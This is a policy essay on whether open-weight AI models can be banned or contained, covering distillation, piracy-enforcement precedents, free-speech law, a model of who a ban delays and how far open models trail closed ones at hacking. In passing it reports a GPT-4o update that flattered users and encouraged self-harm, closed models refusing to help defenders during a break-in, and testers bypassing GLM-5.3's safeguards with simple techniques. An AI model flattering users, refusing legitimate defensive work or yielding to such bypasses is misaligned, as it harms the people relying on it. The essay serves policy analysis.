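Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $800,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a large training run. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner say that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities taken from American models this way. They may be overstating this, since Chinese laboratories also publish a good deal of original research.

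By October 2026, the developers of closed models could make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that asked suspiciously similar questions, and limiting how much output one customer could collect. They could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model, and warn one another about suspicious customers.

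These measures only partly work, probably because distillers can spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop such an account would annoy many honest customers. Identity checks are more promising, but a distiller can buy answers from a legitimate customer or go through a reseller in another country.

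A developer could prevent most distillation by giving its strongest model only to customers it had vetted. American firms did something like this with Mythos, for other reasons. Open-weight developers would then have no strong model to copy and would have to spend more on their own research. The closed developer would lose most of its customers for that model, and many defenders who could have used it to fix their software would have to wait for access.

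## What happens to files that have already been copied

Controls on developers and chips apply to unpublished models. They do nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 and many other models that people have already downloaded. The history of drug enforcement is a poor guide to these copies, because running a file does not use it up the way taking a drug does.

### Why seizing copies does not shrink the supply

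The stock of a drug in a country changes from month to month:

stock next month = stock now + production and imports − use − seizures.

If dealers hold 200 kilograms of a drug and users consume 100 a month, the supply runs out two months after imports end. If police also seize 50 kilograms, it runs out two weeks sooner.

Running a model subtracts nothing from the stock of copies. When police confiscate a hard drive, they take the file from one owner, who can get it again from anyone else who has it. To end the supply, they would have to eliminate every copy. If N people hold the file and each independently deletes it with probability d, the chance that no copy survives is

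d^N.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy of a file, and each is 99 per cent likely to obey an order to delete it. The chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten copies survive. If everyone who still has the file then gives it to one new person a week, and the recipients do the same, ten copies become more than 10,000 in ten weeks. Real holders do not decide independently, since a frightening penalty would influence all of them, but there are far more than 1,000 of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone.

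They contrast gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers of open-weight models also cannot make users install updates that fix flaws, and that companies building on a model inherit its flaws.

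A release is therefore irreversible in the sense that somebody will always have the file. But some people who want the model may be unable to find a copy, trust it or afford to run it.

### What it takes to run a large model

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory, usually on specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory. The table shows how many H200s it takes just to hold the weights of models of different sizes, at one byte per weight.

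| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 8 GB | None: an ordinary computer will do |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 117 GB | 1 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 501 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 20 |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Compressing the weights lowers them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a compressed form that runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and K3 would fit on ten H200s if compressed to half a byte per weight.

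Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so an uncompressed K3 would occupy three servers, or 24 chips. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the total is $96 an hour, or about $840,000 for a year of continuous use. That would deter a hobbyist and many small criminal groups. But somebody who needed K3 for a single weekend would pay only about $4,600, so the cost of hardware restrains constant use of a large model much more than use for one job.

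Renting chips also involves a cloud company, which knows who is paying and could refuse the customer. A user who wants to avoid that has to buy the chips or settle for a smaller model. This becomes less of an obstacle over time, because chips improve and the file stays the same size.

### How a copy goes out of date

If a ban stopped new releases, existing copies would fall further behind the best closed models every month. They would also lose commercial value, since the OpenRouter data showed that customers soon leave a model that newer ones have overtaken. But K3 will write the same program in 2030 as it did in 2026, so its capacity for harm will fall only if the world becomes better protected against it.

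In cybersecurity, a copied model may well become less dangerous as newer models appear. Defenders can use the newer models to find and repair the flaws that K3 would find, although some organisations take years to install repairs. But if a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, its instructions would work just as well five years later, unless governments had prepared vaccines or other defences. A fake sexual image of a real person also does just as much harm when newer programs can make more convincing ones.

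Owners can also improve an old copy by applying new methods to it. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from methods developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. An improved copy would probably still fall behind the best new models, but by less than an unimproved one.

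### What closing file-sharing sites achieved

Governments have tried for more than twenty years to suppress files that anyone can copy, mostly pirated music and films. Several studies measured what happened when governments closed or blocked popular sites.

Megaupload let users store large files and share links to them. It held 25,000 terabytes of data, much of it pirated film, and reportedly accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department shut it down and seized its servers. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) studied the effect on online film sales by comparing countries where Megaupload had been more and less popular. In the month before the closure, nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain had visited it or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States. If the closure turned pirates into customers,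 sales should have risen most in countries like Spain.

After Megaupload closed, the studios' revenue from online sales and rentals across 12 countries was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher over the next 18 weeks than it would have been without the closure. This estimate assumes that nothing else increased sales at the same time in the countries that used Megaupload most. Before the closure, a country's use of Megaupload was unrelated to its sales trend, which supports the assumption. But the study measured purchases, not piracy, so it cannot show how many users moved to another pirate site.

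Police got a different result when they closed kino.to in June 2011. The site hosted no films but linked to films stored elsewhere, and it had 79 per cent of the German market for unlicensed streaming. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses records of every web page visited that year by 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. German visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 per cent relative to the other countries. People who had used kino.to cut their visits by about 27 per cent, far less than if they had stopped when the site disappeared. The study found little sign that they turned to legal services.

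In the six months after kino.to was closed, the site that had been second to it took a third of the market, a newcomer took another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The police would then have had to close many sites to achieve what closing one might have done before.

News of kino.to's closure also increased piracy among some readers. Germans who had never used the site but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent, mainly after reading articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. These readers may already have been growing curious about piracy, so the news may not have caused the whole increase. Still, a government that bans a particular AI model similarly draws attention to it and suggests that it is worth having.

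Britain ordered internet providers to block pirate sites but left the sites running. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular site, in 2012, followed by 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. After the 2012 block, users of The Pirate Bay switched to other pirate sites and did not increase their use of legal ones. After both the 2013 and 2014 blocks, total piracy fell and affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by 7 to 12 per cent.

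The researchers attribute this to the effort of finding a new pirate site and the risk of malicious software. When one site is blocked, its users probably know another, but when dozens are blocked at once they have to search, and a legal subscription starts to look easier. Blocking many sites may also have convinced people that the authorities were serious.

The study followed users for only three months after each round, as Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) points out, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted. Legal streaming may also have become a better alternative between 2012 and 2014, which would make the later rounds look more effective than the first even if the number of blocked sites made no difference. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang disclosed that their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wants governments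 to block pirate sites, but said the association had no control over the work.

Danaher and colleagues also suggest why Megaupload's closure worked better than kino.to's. Seizing Megaupload's servers removed the films and broke links on many other sites, and replacing such a large library was expensive. Closing kino.to removed only a list of links, which others could rebuild cheaply.

Deleting an open-weight model from a site removes the file itself, as the Megaupload closure did, but one model is much easier to replace than Megaupload's library. That library was about as large as 9,000 copies of K3, and its users relied on it for thousands of different films. People who want a banned model need only one file, which many others already have. Removing it from one popular site would therefore probably have little more effect than the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay. A government could do better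 by getting all the well-known sites to remove the model at once, but some of them are in China, where an American order has no force.

Laws aimed at users had some effect on music piracy. According to Aguiar and colleagues' review of earlier work, new enforcement laws in France and Sweden raised music sales by about a quarter, but the effect faded after six months. A ban on using open weights might also deter people most when it is new, before they learn how rarely anyone is caught.

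### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy suddenly cut off access to an AI service in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study, attracted attention for finding that Italian programmers' output fell by half. It used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The measure that halved was the chance that a programmer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 per cent. This drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only in the first two working days. Broader measures of their output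 showed no clear change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study that has since replaced that paper, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the block. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine tasks such as fixing errors. Less experienced ones were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days after the block, and the quality of their work also rose, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to correct.

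The researchers found some evidence that Italians quickly began using tools to get round the block, and GitHub's AI assistant remained available, so these results do not show that programmers obeyed the block. Nor do they measure the effect a similar block would have today. Losing access would now be much more disruptive, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 often got programming questions wrong, while current models can complete tasks that take a skilled programmer a day.

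Financial analysts seem to have lost more. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italians' reports contained less text that appeared AI-written, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, but it should make them for both groups. The block may have affected analysts more than programmers because analysts tend to work for banks and brokers that take regulators seriously.

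OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off throughout Italy because it ran the service. Nobody could switch off an open-weight model that Italians already had on their own machines, though a government could still order hosting companies to stop offering it.

### The models of real people that left Civitai

The closest precedent for removing open weights comes from image generation. Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models. Many of these are adapters, small files that change what a larger model produces, for instance so that it draws a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 items it surveyed on the site, about 15 per cent, were labelled as imitating a real person. Such models overwhelmingly depicted women, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), and people used some of them to make sexual images without consent.

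In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The site gave uploaders a short time before it removed the files, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face by July.

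If the earlier survey is a fair guide to how many models Civitai removed, about 15 per cent of them reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. People may have posted others elsewhere or kept them privately. But the share of files that survived is a poor measure of how many people kept using them. After the removals, most visitors to Civitai could no longer find these models by browsing a popular site and had to know where to look. Nobody seems to have measured whether they made fewer images as a result.

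The problem continued after the first wave of copying. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics found that Hugging Face was still hosting tools that could make sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual material, but it hosts so many models that it relies heavily on people to report violations.

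Civitai's notice period gave users time to make copies, and a legislature would find it hard to avoid doing the same. Congress has to publish and debate a bill before passing it, and anyone who fears a ban can download the models in the meantime. A ban on releasing future models avoids this problem because the public doesn't have those files to copy yet.

### Two meanings of an effective ban

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, has argued that a ban could keep companies from hosting or using weights even if individuals still downloaded them. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models because their weights are freely available online (Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*). *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*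 (Uko, 2026) also reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

Both views can be right because they use different tests of success. If most companies obeyed a ban but anyone who wanted a copy could still get one, the ban would have worked by Mollick's test and failed by Chan's. Chan thinks the government could bar its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, which is a smaller version of what Mollick describes.

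How to judge a ban depends on its purpose. If Congress wants to stop American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers or putting models with hidden flaws into their products, it matters little that a student can still run K3. But compliance by banks and airlines matters very little if the goal is to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals.

Mollick's prediction is plausible, since companies have more to lose than private users. The Italian analysts fit this pattern. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s also restrained companies more than individuals. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world within a few years of its release in 1991, despite the controls. Netscape complied by giving foreign customers a version of its web browser with much weaker encryption. For years the controls affected what ordinary people abroad used, although anyone determined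 to get strong encryption could.

Websites that host models can also act quickly against a single notorious one. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a 2022 case in which a researcher trained a language model on 130 million posts from an extremist message board and put it on Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive offered to keep the model online with more warnings and fewer features that made it easy to use. The staff then decided to block it completely, although the company had no policy for such a case at the time.

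Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. They don't estimate how many people are in each group. The British piracy study supports their view of casual users, since having to search even a modest amount changed what some people did, and the Civitai case supports their view of motivated ones.

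A hosting ban would be harder to apply to modified models, because a site can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file but not every modified version. Researchers are developing ways to mark weights and to test whether one model was derived from another. According to Bengio and colleagues, no such mark yet reliably survives changes to the model.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That is a reason to require hosts to watch for misuse rather than forbid them to offer the model, at least when the worry is crime. The argument is weaker when the worry is dependence on China, because monitoring a Chinese model for misuse does not make users less dependent on it.

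### Whether publishing weights is speech

Courts could also strike down an American ban under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from publishing something or makes them get official permission first. If weights count as speech, a law requiring a licence to release them could be a prior restraint.

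The nearest precedents are the encryption cases. American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so posting it online, where foreigners could read it, required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the text in which they write a program, to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

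This precedent is weaker than people often suppose. The majority stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In 2001 a third appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

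Weights may receive less First Amendment protection than source code because nobody can read trillions of numbers and understand an argument, whereas a programmer can read source code and learn how a program works. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although it treats an agency's restriction on open release as a form of prior restraint.

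Other lawyers disagree. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It questions whether a model's answers are messages from one person to another, since a chatbot can state opinions that nobody at the company holds, but says that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

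How courts classify weights would determine how much the government has to prove. If weights are not speech, Congress needs only a reasonable purpose. If courts treat them like the DVD program, the government must show that a restriction serves an important interest and does not limit much more speech than necessary. A ban on models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would have a fair chance of meeting that standard, much better than a ban on all open weights. If weights are pure speech, even the narrower ban would be hard to defend.

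*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court listed the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove there that the film is unprotected. Anthropic's draft bill comes close to meeting these requirements, and the court hearing that critics called a weakness might help the law survive a challenge. The survival of Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would depend more on its deadlines and on how easily developers could appeal.

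These protections are risky when the danger is urgent. A court can review a refusal while a film remains unreleased, and it can do the same with unpublished weights. But if the law allows release by default once a deadline passes, a later ruling for the government cannot undo the release. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the review to start well before the planned release date.

A ban on Chinese models would also raise a First Amendment problem. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down limits on communist mail from abroad. Whether a ban survived in court would therefore depend on the government's reasons for it. A State Department spokesperson said in July that Chinese models are "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", but a ban on that ground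 would target the ideas in the models, which courts rarely allow. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, citing the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That argument would apply to a service that Moonshot runs from Beijing, but not to K3 on an American company's own servers, which need not send anything to China. The government would have to rely on other dangers there, such as hidden flaws or help with cyberattacks.

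## Which users a ban delays, and for how long

If people who want banned models behave like people who wanted pirated films, a ban will turn away many casual users and few determined ones. Its value depends on who those users are. Stopping only a tenth of all users would be valuable if that tenth included most of the criminals, but a ban that mostly stopped people using the models to defend themselves could do harm, even if it stopped nine tenths of all users.

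### Casual and heavy users

Gambling bans seem to have deterred casual players more than heavy ones. Most Norwegians who played slot machines stopped when the machines were removed, but many of the problem gamblers in SINTEF's small sample gambled as much as before or more. In the Netherlands, the few people who use illegal sites seem to lose far more than other gamblers. Alcohol prices similarly affect heavy drinking less than drinking overall. *Effects of Beverage Alcohol Price and Tax Levels on Drinking* (Wagenaar, Salois and Komro, 2009) reviewed 112 studies and found average price elasticities from −0.46 for beer to −0.80 for spirits, but only −0.28 for heavy drinking.

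Australia's heroin shortage is an exception. The heroin users surveyed in Sydney bought much less, although many were presumably dependent on the drug. Norwegian and Dutch gamblers could find another game within minutes, but heroin was scarce all over Sydney, so even heavy users who might ignore a prohibition had trouble finding it.

With AI, the heaviest users are not the most dangerous. A company may run a customer-service assistant all day, while an attacker might need a model only briefly. How long a ban would leave each kind of user without a comparable model matters more than how much they use one.

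### Three groups and their waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this question mathematically, using three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if a developer withholds an AI model. They might steal its weights, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic misusers do harm when a capable model is easy to get, but don't go to such trouble to get one. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

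Under a restriction, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ per year. In any short period, someone still waiting finds a substitute with probability λ times the length of the period. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If someone has several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of the routes' rates.

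Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which makes the average waits about 13 and 17 months. To compare the two groups over the long run, the model adds up the time each would have the ability under a restriction, counting later time for less. With a discount rate of ρ, each group has the ability for this share of the discounted time:

λ / (λ + ρ).

The share of discounted time in which a group has the ability rises with λ, the rate at which the group gains access. A restriction therefore gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when their rate exceeds the defenders'. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries would have the ability for 73 per cent of the discounted time and defenders for 67 per cent, because the restriction delays defenders longer.

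It is unclear whether adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Many defenders can buy a good closed model with a credit card, while a known criminal group has to hide who it is. But closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff during a break-in, so a defender with an account may still lack the ability when they need it. Commey shows that the effect of release depends heavily on how fast each group finds substitutes. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much ability to adversaries as to defenders after one year.

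### What release adds within a year

Publishing the weights gives everyone the ability at once, so it makes a difference only to people who would still have been waiting. If the ability is worth q to someone, release has on average added this much by time t:

q × e^(−λt).

| Who | λ | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Share of q that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
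| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other source | about 0 | Indefinite | about 0% | nearly 100% |
| Anyone who waits 5.5 months on average | 2.2 | 5.5 months | 89% | 11% |

The rates for adversaries and defenders are Commey's assumptions. The last row is an illustration based on roughly the current lag between the best closed and open-weight models.

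On Commey's assumptions, release adds the most to opportunists, followed by defenders and then sophisticated adversaries. The additions for defenders (0.47) and sophisticated adversaries (0.43) are close, and they reflect Commey's assumption that the ability is worth slightly more to an adversary (1.10) than to a defender (0.95).

A rate of zero for opportunists makes sense only if nobody else publishes a comparable model. When a foreign developer publishes one, opportunists can download it the same day as everyone else. The last row would then apply to them too, and an American release ban would deny them only 11 per cent of the ability's value after a year, instead of nearly all of it. Commey's formulas leave out such shared events because they treat each group's wait as independent.

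The results also depend on the assumption of a constant rate. With a constant rate and an average wait of 5.5 months, release adds 58 per cent of the ability's full value after three months and 11 per cent after a year. If everyone waited exactly 5.5 months, release would add the full value until then and nothing afterwards. Actual waits probably fall between these two cases, since developers publish at irregular intervals but seldom leave a gap of several years.

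A joint international ban would lower λ. Suppose 1.8 of λ's value of 2.2 comes from the chance that a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, and 0.4 from theft and all other routes. If the United States and China both stopped such releases, λ would fall to 0.4 and the average wait would rise from 5.5 months to two and a half years. A release would then add 67 per cent of the ability's value after a year, so withholding the model would prevent about six times as much as it would without the joint ban.

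This split is hypothetical, and the actual fall would probably be smaller. In Commey's model, adversaries choose to put more effort into getting a substitute when an easy route closes. A joint ban would therefore encourage theft. It would also make defenders wait longer, unless they had access to closed models.

### When release beats control

To find out when release is better for society, Commey weighs the harm from adversaries and opportunists against the harm defenders prevent and the other benefits of open weights. In the simplest version of the model, these terms combine linearly.

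Suppose the discounted harm would be 100 if adversaries had the ability from the start, and that publishing the weights would bring benefits worth 40 more than controlling access. If adversaries could never get the ability without a release, publishing would be worse than control by 60. But if they find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, they have the ability for 73 per cent of the discounted time anyway. Control then prevents only 27 of the harm, so release is better by 13.

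If θ stands for the shortfall as a share of the full harm, here 0.6, release becomes better than control once the adversaries' rate exceeds

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

With ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.53, or an average wait of 23 months. If the shortfall were 80 instead of 60, the threshold would be 1.4, or about nine months, and control would be better at Commey's assumed rate. Control would be better with either shortfall under the joint ban in the earlier example, where the rate is 0.4.

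Sometimes no threshold exists, because the speed at which adversaries find substitutes doesn't change whether release is better than restriction. Release is worse at any speed if opportunists would do enough damage or if the permanent loss of control is harmful enough. It is better at any speed if open weights bring large enough benefits.

A fuller version of the model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. In this version, a large gap between attackers and defenders can do disproportionate harm. On Commey's main assumptions, early access for defenders performs best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access performs much worse, and release with almost no safeguards performs worst. The best head start for defenders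 is 1.72 years, but Commey considered none longer than two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

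In Commey's model, the case for a ban depends more on opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, than on the outlaws of the slogan, who would get it anyway. Controlled access won in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter of the range where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they found them fastest. Its share varied more with the harm opportunists did, from 2.5 per cent in the quarter where they did least to 38.2 per cent in the quarter where they did most.

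All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to find a substitute, or how many attackers only a public release would enable. Commey also kept some assumptions fixed throughout, including the discount rate. That rate is 0.35 a year, so harm five years from now counts for only 17 per cent as much as harm today, which is hard to justify if the harm is a pandemic. The model includes a separate penalty for irreversible releases, but its size is also assumed.

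### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer attacks on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it ran only a few.

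Other estimates differ, partly because they measure other abilities. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a general index compiled by Epoch AI. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's hacking index to assess Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3.

Their results suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but only one from December 2025 overall. CAISI (2026) had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks.

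The measured lag can depend as much on the choice of test as on the ability being tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make some open-weight models look better than they are.

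The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee say the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in cybersecurity. They relied on Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found a five-month lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. That is only a month or two shorter than Lee and Barry's estimate for the same model. The lag has not clearly shrunk since the summer. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model whose weights Moonshot published in November matched a closed model from June.

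The committees' claims about safety are better supported than their claims about the lag. A model six months behind the frontier is much more dangerous now than in 2025, because frontier models have become so much more capable. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, have broken into a better protected network where the testers had not planted a way in. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

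### Why the lag is only part of the wait

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a comparable open-weight one. An adversary's wait can be shorter, because he may be able to steal weights or trick a closed model into helping him. He doesn't have to wait at all if an older model is good enough for his purpose.

The wait can also be longer than the lag, because a user who has downloaded a model still needs the hardware to run it and the knowledge to use its answers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Hosting companies remove the hardware obstacle by running models for their customers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt to break into its simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices that low may attract opportunists who would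 never rent a cluster of chips.

The lag also depends on what developers are free to publish, so it can't be used to predict what would happen under a ban that stopped them. If China joined a ban, the Chinese releases that now keep the lag short would end. If the United States acted alone, the lag would apply only to an American open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. Withholding a less capable one would delay nobody if a Chinese equivalent were already available, as it might be.

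Restrictions on use would have a different effect, the one the slogan describes. If American defenders obeyed a rule against running Chinese models and criminals did not, the rule would lower only the defenders' λ. If both groups started at 2.2 and the rule reduced the defenders' rate to 0.70, then after a year 89 per cent of criminals would have a comparable model, but only half of defenders would.

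### What defenders do with the time

A delay protects people only if defenders use it. Commey's formula for a head start gives the chance that a defender puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish the work, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey assumes μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average.

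A five-month head start would succeed 55 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a two-week head start. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because some adversaries would find a substitute first. For an organisation that takes two years on average to install protection, five months would be enough only 16 per cent of the time.

There are precedents for both a longer and a shorter delay. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who had it found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. That is a substantial number, though the flaws still had to be fixed after they were found. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*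 (2026). Two weeks would have been too little time for most defenders, even if Zhipu had given them all a copy on the first day.

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive it, so attackers can study the fix to find the flaw while users are still vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Software companies could reduce this risk by sending out updates faster, which would also make any delay from a ban more useful.

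In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different defenders. A large cloud company can protect millions of customers with one update, while a hospital may have old equipment that nobody can update without taking it out of service.

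Built-in safeguards can also delay opportunists. Commey finds that they can be worth having even though sophisticated users remove them, if they deter enough casual misuse and don't hinder defenders too often. GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak by this standard. In a test by Anthropic, which sells a rival closed model, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The test did not measure how many casual users would give up after one refusal, but the result suggests that the safeguards would not hold back anyone willing to look up a method.

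### Waiting for a first serious incident

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people worried about open weights should not try to ban them yet. He thinks democracies are reluctant to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after the first one. Campaigning for a ban in advance would use up much goodwill and probably fail, while a ban after a serious incident would need little campaigning. Acting early is therefore worthwhile only against dangers where waiting for the first incident would be too late.

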